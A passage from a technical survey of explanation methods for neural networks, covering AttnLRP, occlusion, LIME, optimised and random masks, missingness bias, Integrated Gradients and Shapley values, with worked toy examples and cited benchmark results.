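| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Rules of 2022, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Rules of 2022, γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP comes first in every column, but the reason differs between images and text. On images, most of the gain comes from the γ-rule, which raises the 2022 method's score from 2.53 to 6.06. The new attention rules add only 0.13, and γ has to be tuned to the model and dataset. On text, Achtibat and colleagues saw little noise and kept the ε-rule, so the improvement there comes from the new rules. The test feeds the models off-distribution inputs, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the scores are better evidence of how the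 methods rank than of how current models behave.

AttnLRP also takes little compute. It needs about two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is, while removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each. It also gives a relevance score to every neuron inside the model. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron associated with cold that helped the model complete "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The amplification may have caused most of this change, which weakens the experiment as evidence for the scores.

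### Since 2025

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that these rules ignore positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that represents token order. This breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a token's position. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP scores differ from the effect of removing one token at a time.

The rule for products has the same weakness as DeepLIFT, since its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. If a network computes a × b × c by multiplying a and b first, c gets half the relevance and a and b get a quarter each. If it multiplies b and c first, a gets half and b and c get a quarter each.

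Other work has made LRP easier to apply. Researchers used to have to write rules for each new architecture, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches them to the basic operations that deep-learning software already records when it computes gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP to forecasting models by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, much as Ancona and colleagues had described for older networks. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model that handles both images and text generates its answer, to reduce false statements.

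LRP still does well in removal tests. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared explanation methods on three transformers for gene-activity data, two of them built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The test masked genes in order of their scores, and LRP was the most faithful method on all three models.

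## Changing the input to see what matters, 2013 to 2026

Gradients and relevance propagation both work backwards through the network's layers. A more direct approach is to ignore the layers, change part of the input (a perturbation) and see how the output changes. Many perturbation methods work on any model that returns a number, even one on somebody else's server. The difficulty is deciding which parts to change together and what to replace them with.

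### Covering one part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier recognised objects or only the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In this method, known as occlusion, a region's score is the drop it causes:

score of region i = F(x) − F(x with region i covered).

In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most, so the strongest activity inside the network was a poor guide to what the output depended on.

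Occlusion fails on the alarm with two smoke detectors, min(1, x1 + x2), at the input (2, 1). Removing either reading leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough to keep it there, so both detectors score 0. The gradient also gives both a score of 0, but because the function is saturated at this input. Photographs often contain similar redundancy, such as a dog's two ears.

Occlusion makes the opposite mistake when a network needs both features. If the output is the smaller of the two readings, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

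### LIME: many random masks and a linear model

One remedy is to remove several features at once, in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For a photograph, LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes thousands of copies of the image, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the network on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are visible (z_i = 1) and which are greyed out (z_i = 0), and uses each superpixel's weight in this model as its score.

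The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It minimises

the sum over all copies of π(z) × (F(z) − b − w·z)²,

where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only a fixed number of nonzero weights, for example ten.

The alarm has only four possible masks. Suppose that the weight shrinks by a factor q for every detector that is off:

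| Detectors left on | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | q |
| Second only | 1 | q |
| Neither | 0 | q² |

The best-fitting linear model gives each detector a score of q/(1 + q). With equal weighting (q = 1), both scores are 1/2, so LIME finds the redundant causes that occlusion missed. With q = 0.1, each score is about 0.09, and the scores fall to zero as the weighting narrows around the full input. LIME then becomes equivalent to occlusion, because only the copies with one feature missing still influence the scores. A different weighting of the masks would make the scores Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing credit.

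The scores also depend on whether the linear model includes the constant b. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula leaves it out, which forces the model to predict zero when everything is off. In the alarm example, this would give each detector 2/3 with equal weighting, approaching 1/2 as the weighting narrows. None of these versions gives the first detector more credit for its larger reading, because the linear model's inputs record only whether each detector is on or off.

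Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered in each review, ten at most. LIME found over 90% of these words. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

LIME also exposed a real flaw in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate.

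In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two of the ten were wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

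| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The flaw was also very easy to show on a heatmap, since it occupied its own part of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because switching superpixels off doesn't isolate the tone of the whole image.

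### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for a single informative mask instead of drawing many at random. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete, usually by heavy blurring). In what they call the deletion game, the goal is to destroy the network's confidence in a class while deleting as little as possible. The search minimises

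p(m) + λ₁ × the sum of (1 − m_i) + λ₂ × the roughness of m,

where p(m) is the probability of the class for the masked image, and roughness grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. The preservation game asks instead for the smallest region that keeps the probability high. Both use gradient descent, so they need access to the network's gradients.

The roughness penalty is needed because networks respond strangely to some unnatural patterns, and an unrestricted search finds those patterns. In one photograph, the search drew swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also used a coarse 28 by 28 mask, enlarged it smoothly, and shifted it randomly by a few pixels during the search. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls such tricks key to the method's visually compelling results. Some of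 the maps' neatness must therefore come from the restrictions, not the network.

One mask unexpectedly covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce in a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce". Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the images with that label, and spoons seemed to be more common in them than jars.

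The two games can give different answers. In the alarm example, if deletion scales a reading towards zero and the penalty on size is small, the deletion game removes both detectors, since the alarm sounds as long as either keeps working. The preservation game keeps half of the first reading and none of the second, because a total of 1 is enough. The starting point also matters, because a deletion search that began with the alarm's unmasked input would never move, as the gradient there is zero. Fong and Vedaldi started from a circular mask that already suppressed most of the class's score.

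Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected to the earlier method's penalties. Probability, size and roughness have no common unit, so different values of λ₁ and λ₂ give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead set the mask's area in advance. For each of several areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, they looked for the smooth mask that kept the class's logit highest. The explanation is the smallest mask that restores the logit to its value on the full image. In one of their examples, a mask keeping about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

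### Averaging random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, went back to random masks but dropped the linear model. RISE scores a pixel by the network's average output over the masks that keep that pixel. With N random masks M₁, …, M_N, the estimate is

S(i) ≈ 1/(N × E[M]) × the sum over n of F(x ⊙ M_n) × M_n(i),

where x ⊙ M_n is the image with each pixel multiplied by its mask value, and E[M] is the average mask value. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. RISE enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it at random. Switching single pixels on and off would allow far too many masks, and might trigger the same strange responses that Fong and Vedaldi had found.

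RISE showed that a network's answer "cow" for a photograph of sheep came from the one black sheep in it. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network's training data contained few black sheep.

For the alarm, both detectors score 1, because the output is 1 whenever either is on. But a third input that the alarm ignores would score 0.75, the average output over all masks. Only the differences between pixels' RISE scores are therefore informative. Subtracting the overall average would give the ignored input 0 and each detector 0.25.

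### What the methods cost

The table shows how often each method runs the network to explain one image, with the settings that the researchers used.

| Method | Runs of the network | Needs gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | 441 forward | no |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 forward | no |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward | no |
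| Optimised mask (2017) | 300 forward, 300 backward | yes |
| Fixed-area masks (2019), six areas | 9,600 forward, 9,600 backward | yes |

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception. Faster hardware has made this much less of a problem for image classifiers, but the number of model runs still matters when each run takes a lot of compute.

It isn't clear that the extra runs produce a better map. Fong and colleagues compared methods on the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls on the named object. Across two networks and two sets of photographs, their fixed-area masks beat RISE in all four combinations, but Grad-CAM beat both in three. Like the ImageNet localisation challenge, though, this test can penalise a faithful map. RISE did beat Grad-CAM in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, which removed or added pixels in order of their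 scores.

### Is the network responding to the mask?

All these methods feed the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the output may change because the grey or black patches look odd rather than because they hide something important. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a method reveals an oval region on a plain background, the network may classify it as a balloon.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how serious this is in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Across the dataset, predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of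 an image was black, they were largely unrelated to its content. Removing the least relevant squares first also changed the predictions quickly, so the loss of evidence can't be the main cause.

This makes LIME's scores unreliable for such a network. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations using eight different colours to fill the missing squares. For ResNet-50, the top-scoring squares under one colour matched those under another barely more often than randomly chosen squares would.

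Networks newer than ResNet-50 (2015) can have this problem too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible.

### Softer and more realistic replacements

Blurring part of an image takes little computation and avoids the sharp edges of black squares. Fong and Vedaldi found that it led to fewer artefacts than a constant colour or noise. But blurring may not remove the feature, because, as Petsiuk and colleagues note, a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains. Blurred images are also unnatural.

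In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues used a generative model to fill the removed parts of an image with plausible content. Their method, FIDO, learns a probability of keeping each pixel. At every step it draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps with the generative model, and adjusts the probabilities to keep as few pixels as possible while preserving the class. When the researchers removed pixels at random from 1,000 images, the classifier's probability for the correct class stayed much higher with generated content in the gaps than with blur, noise or average colours.

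FIDO's maps needed fewer pixels than the alternatives to lower the classifier's score by a given amount. The test filled the gaps with the same generator FIDO had used, which gave it an advantage, although two weaker ways of filling in from the surroundings also beat blur and noise. FIDO located objects less accurately with the generator than with blur, and much less accurately than Grad-CAM did. Chang and colleagues had expected a poor result because their maps pick out small informative areas, not whole objects.

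FIDO took about a minute per image on one graphics processor and needs a generator trained on the relevant kind of data. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the results can only be as good as the generator. Generators have improved greatly since 2018, but given a dog's body with the head missing, a better generator may well fill the head back in. The class score then hardly drops, and the head appears not to matter. Realistic filling therefore makes the redundancy problem worse. It also makes the map depend on both the classifier and the generator.

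### Changing the network instead

Transformers allow another solution because they take an image as a list of patches, and Jain and colleagues left the removed patches off that list. Their vision transformer kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME's explanations no longer depended on a replacement colour, because none was used. This method takes almost no extra work, but it does not help explain convolutional networks.

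One can train such networks on masked images so that these images are no longer unusual to them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image removed at random, after which masking changed its predictions much less often. Retraining takes a lot of computing and requires access to the weights. It also produces a different network, so an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the one already in use.

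Sridhar and colleagues argue that such heavy measures are often unnecessary. Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits z on masked inputs with a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one. They tested MCal on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked best on the brain scans. XGBoost, a popular program for tabular data, has built-in support for missing values, but this support made the bias worse on two datasets.

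Their measure of bias is weak. It compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs, so a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score. Accuracy on masked inputs held up, so that didn't happen here, and LIME's explanations of the corrected model also improved on the brain scans. It is more troubling that MCal's fitting target is still "tumor" when a mask hides the whole tumour and removes the evidence for that answer.

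Fitting MCal takes little compute but requires the logits for many pairs of masked and intact inputs, which some commercial models don't provide. MCal can also overfit when there are many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full correction has about a million parameters. Sridhar and colleagues describe a related 2025 method by Decker, Tresp and Buettner that corrects a model's confidence on perturbed inputs but not its drift towards particular classes.

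## Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, 2017 to 2026

Most of the methods above started from a procedure, such as taking a gradient or covering a patch, and researchers then judged the maps it produced. In 2017, two teams instead started with a list of properties that an attribution should have and looked for a method that has all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at Integrated Gradients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, arrived at Shapley values, a rule for sharing credit that Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953.

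### Five properties

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to properties that an attribution method should satisfy because they could not find a test they trusted. If a network's score hardly drops when someone scrambles the top-ranked pixels, the attribution may be wrong, but the network may also be flawed or reacting to an unnatural image. None of the tests they could think of distinguished between these explanations.

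They called the properties axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
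- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The gradient violates sensitivity. In the alarm with two smoke detectors, min(1, x1 + x2), a reading of (2, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient there is zero. DeepLIFT credits the first detector for the increase, but it violates implementation invariance, because its scores depend on how the network computes the function. Gradients depend only on the function itself. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore wanted a method that uses only gradients but takes them along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

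### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, changing all the features at the same rate. It averages each feature's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. Completeness takes two lines to prove. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the path. Then:

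1. By the chain rule, g′(α) = the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i.
2. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

For the alarm at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the path is (2α, α), so the readings add up to 3α. Both slopes are 1 for the first third of the path, until this sum reaches 1, and 0 after that. Each average slope is therefore 1/3, and the scores are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. Unlike DeepLIFT's scores, these are the same for every wiring of the alarm.

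In practice, users approximate the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. With m = 50, the readings add up to less than 1 at 16 of the points, so the alarm's scores are 0.64 and 0.32, which add up to 0.96 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is off. A correct total doesn't guarantee that every score is accurate, because errors can cancel.

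Integrated Gradients helped researchers find faults in two networks. One, which sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions. In the other, which screened molecules for drug activity, several atoms got identical scores although they had different neighbours. A flaw in the architecture made atoms of the same type contribute identically if they had the same number of each kind of bond.

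Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths can satisfy all five axioms, so the axioms don't single out one method. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other sets of axioms do single out Integrated Gradients. One set replaces symmetry with a stronger condition called symmetric monotonicity.

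### The choice of baseline

None of these axioms specifies which baseline to use. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the alarm's scores become 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to its rise in volume from 0.5 to 1. With a baseline of (1, 0), the alarm is already at full volume, so both detectors score zero.

Integrated Gradients multiplies by the factor (x_i − x′_i), so a black cat's pixels get zero attribution when the baseline is black. A white baseline fixes this for the cat, but it gives a white swan's pixels zero attribution.

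Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. The baseline should also contain no signal. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If this photograph were the baseline, the attributions could reflect the alteration. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, but they can produce different maps. For text, the researchers set the numbers that represent each word to zero. No real word has this representation, but unimportant words tend to have small numbers after training, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for an unimportant word.

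The zero factor can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of zero, and all the credit goes to features the applicant can change.

When no single baseline is clearly best, one can average the attributions over many. Expected gradients, which Deng and colleagues place in the same family as Integrated Gradients, uses baselines from the training data. A black pixel then scores zero only against baselines that are also black at that position. The scores account for the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines, which may not be what the user wanted to know. The paths also pass through odd images, since the halfway point between two photographs looks like a double exposure.

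### Other paths

Even with a good baseline, the straight path can produce noisy maps. Networks such as Inception saturate early on this path, so the rest of it adds little to the total attribution. Individual pixels can still have large positive and negative gradients on that later part, which cancel in the total but appear as specks in the map.

Several methods therefore change the path. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the output changes erratically. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Others use generative models to keep the intermediate images realistic.

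A newer method comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns and ranks the patterns by size. For example, suppose that a tiny image differs from a black baseline by

| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |

The largest pattern is 2 in all four cells. The other pattern adds 1 to the two cells that contain 3 and subtracts 1 from the other two. A path that adds the larger pattern first goes from black to an even grey and then to the final image. In photographs, large patterns mostly carry overall shapes, while small ones carry texture and noise. The method fades in the large patterns first, and a setting controls how much the fade-ins overlap. At full overlap, the path is the straight line again.

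Kim and colleagues tested each map by adding pixels in order of importance, then removing them in the same order. The score is the network's average confidence while adding pixels minus its average confidence while removing them, so higher is better. These are the results for ResNet18, a small convolutional network. SAMP searches for a path that concentrates the credit on few pixels.

| Path | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
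|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.466 | 0.275 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

Across three networks and three datasets, the spectral path came first in seven of nine combinations and took only 16% longer than the straight line. But the blur method also uses a different baseline, so its results don't isolate the effect of the path. All three networks are convolutional designs from 2014 and 2015. In a small trial on text, the spectral path came close to the straight line's results only with a large overlap, which makes the two paths nearly the same. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument for the path doesn't prove that the attributions are faithful.

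The new path keeps completeness but loses some of the symmetry. Two pixels with the same value can brighten at different times and get different scores, even if the network treats them alike. Kim and colleagues prove a weaker property, that if flipping an image or rotating it by 90 degrees doesn't change the network's output, the attribution map flips or rotates with the image.

### Shapley values

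Shapley's rule comes from cooperative game theory, where players earn something together and have to divide it. The characteristic function v(S) is the amount that a group S would earn without the other players. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the total rises when they join. Because this depends on who joined earlier, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

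φ_i = the sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of players and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members, where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Passing a vote takes a majority. No party has one alone, but any two have one together, so the second party to join always completes the majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible joining orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with 2 seats.

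Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, v(all players) − v(no players).
- Linearity: the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each game.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

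Efficiency is completeness under another name. Without nullity, one could simply divide the total equally among all the players.

Shapley-value explanations of a prediction treat the features as players in a game and the model's output as their earnings. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used this approach by 2010. Their 2009 version, published with a colleague, retrained the model on every possible subset of the features. Later versions keep the model fixed and fill in the missing features.

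If a missing detector in the alarm reads zero, v is 0 with neither detector and 1 with either or both. Whichever detector joins first gets the full 1, and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2.

### Why the two methods disagree

Integrated Gradients gives the detectors 2/3 and 1/3, while Shapley values give them 1/2 each. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how the methods are related. If we cut each reading into many small increments, treat every increment as a separate player, and add the increments in random order, both readings rise at nearly the same rate, as they do on the straight path. The alarm reaches full volume once about a third of each reading has been added, and two thirds of the volume comes from the first detector. As the increments shrink, the sum of the Shapley values for each detector's increments approaches its Integrated Gradients score.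 By contrast, the ordinary Shapley calculation switches each feature on all at once.

Sundararajan and Najmi also distinguish the methods by proportionality, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. The alarm is such a function, so a reading twice as large gets twice the credit. Shapley values with a fixed baseline instead satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, it never lowers that feature's score.

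Both properties sound reasonable, but each method satisfies only one of them. Shapley values violate proportionality in the alarm example. Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity on the function min(x1, x2), which outputs the smaller of two features. At (1, 2), the first feature is the smaller one along the whole path, so it gets all the credit for the output of 1. If it rises to 3, the second feature becomes the smaller one and gets all the credit, so the first feature's score falls from 1 to 0 even though the output rises to 2. The first feature's Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 1.

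Neither property seems obviously more important, so a user choosing between the methods on principle has to decide which failure would do more harm. In practice, Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, which rules out decision trees. For a photograph, it evaluates the model on dimmer versions of the image, while Shapley values require mixtures of real and replaced pixels. Both kinds of image can be unlike the training data, but the mixtures probably look stranger.

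### SHAP and the cost of exact values

Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every subset of the features. With d features there are 2^d subsets, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30, so exact computation is infeasible for an image with 10,000 pixels. The values can be estimated by sampling random orders of the features, but a single order for that image takes 10,000 runs of the network.

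Lundberg and Lee found a better way to estimate the values, which they called Kernel SHAP (SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that the weights of LIME's linear model are the Shapley values if one drops the limit on the number of features and weights each mask by

π = (d − 1) / [(number of masks with k features on) × k × (d − k)],

where k is the number of features on. With four features, a mask gets a weight of 1/4 if one or three features are on and 1/8 if two are on. Unlike LIME's weighting, this formula treats nearly empty and nearly full masks alike. They are the most informative because they show what a feature does almost alone and what it adds when almost everything else is there.

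The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, so the linear model has to match the output exactly in both cases. For the alarm, this forces the constant to be 0 and the two scores to add up to 1. The two masks that leave one detector on have equal weights and an output of 1, so the fit minimises (1 − φ1)² + (1 − φ2)². With the scores adding up to 1, the solution is φ1 = φ2 = 1/2.

With many features, Kernel SHAP samples the masks and solves for all the scores together. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments, this took fewer model runs than sampling feature orders to reach similar accuracy. They also adapted SHAP to particular kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, each score is the feature's weight times the feature's value minus its average, with the subtraction done first. Deep SHAP passes Shapley values back through a network layer by layer, as DeepLIFT does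 with its contributions. It is fast, but Sundararajan and Najmi point out that its scores, like DeepLIFT's, depend on how the network is wired.

Lundberg and Lee also claimed that three properties are enough to single out Shapley values: completeness, a zero score for missing features, and consistency, which means that a feature's score never falls if a change to the model raises or preserves what the feature adds to every subset. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the product x1 × x2 × x3 when all three features are 1. Always adding the features in the same order gives the last one all the credit. This rule has all three properties but is not the Shapley value, so the proof also needs symmetry.

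### What does "absent" mean?

A more serious problem is that Shapley's theorem starts from a characteristic function, and a model doesn't come with one. The alarm example filled in zeros, a single fixed baseline. Two other choices use the data:

- The marginal characteristic function draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional characteristic function draws them from cases that match the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

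Here x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for the randomly drawn ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

The model in the earlier example outputs x1 and ignores its exact copy, x2. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
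| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two functions differ only in the third row. If x2 is 1, x1 must be 1 too, but the marginal function does not account for this. With the marginal function, x1 adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x2 never adds anything, so the scores are (0.5, 0). With the conditional function, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (0.25, 0.25).

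Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function. That function is hard to compute, so they estimated it as if the features were independent, which amounts to using the marginal function. For correlated features, the values computed by the software therefore differed from those defined in the theory, and researchers disagreed about whether to fix the theory or the software.

### The case for marginal values

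Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the software was right and the theory wrong. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The characteristics may influence each other in complicated ways, but the numbers simply cause the output. To measure the effect of some of these numbers, one sets them by hand and lets the others vary as they normally do. Setting a number by hand gives no information about the others, so their distribution needs no adjustment. The result is the marginal function, and computing it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world.

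On this view, a score of 0.25 for x2 is a mistake, because no change to x2 can affect the output. Janzing and colleagues explain that the score is still consistent with the nullity axiom for Shapley values, because the axiom applies to the characteristic function v and not to the model f. In the conditional version, x2 contributes to v even though it has no effect on f.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in practice. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. This could mislead someone checking whether a model uses a feature it is not supposed to use.

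Conditional values were also extremely sensitive to noise. Adding a tiny amount to the data gave all ten features identical scores. The noise made every measurement unique, so any single one was enough to identify the patient. The first feature in an ordering therefore got all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often. Treating similar patients as matches reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on how similar the patients had to be. Better estimates of the conditional distribution could fix the sensitivity to noise, but not the credit given to unused features, which follows from the definition.

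### The case for conditional values

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal Shapley values depend on how a model behaves on off-distribution inputs, such as records that mix the features of different people.

They tested this on artificial data with 20 features. In normal records, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1% of records, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds when there was the most. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values fail because they mix features from different records, which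 creates new outliers even when the five odd features are missing.

Marginal values arguably describe the detector correctly, since it does flag those mixed records. But the explanation method made those records up, and someone who asks why a particular record is an outlier is not asking about them.

Frye and colleagues also showed that marginal values can hide a model's bias. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. A network can make nearly the same predictions without using sex directly by inferring it from other features.

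The marginal score correctly shows that the new network no longer responds to the entry for sex, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the network's predictions had become independent of sex. Conditional values avoid that error but can lead to another, because they can give credit to sex in any model that uses something correlated with it, including things a lender may have good reason to consider. Marginal values are therefore better for finding which inputs a model responds to, and conditional values are better for finding which information its predictions reflect. Neither can establish on its own that a model discriminates unfairly.

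Conditional values take more work because they require modeling how all the features depend on each other. Frye and colleagues propose either training a generative model to fill in missing features or training a model to predict the characteristic function directly. Both methods add a second model whose errors can affect the explanation.

Researchers still use both marginal and conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues report that SHAP's program for tree models switched to marginal values, while Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional ones to explain reinforcement learning agents.

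### Objections to both

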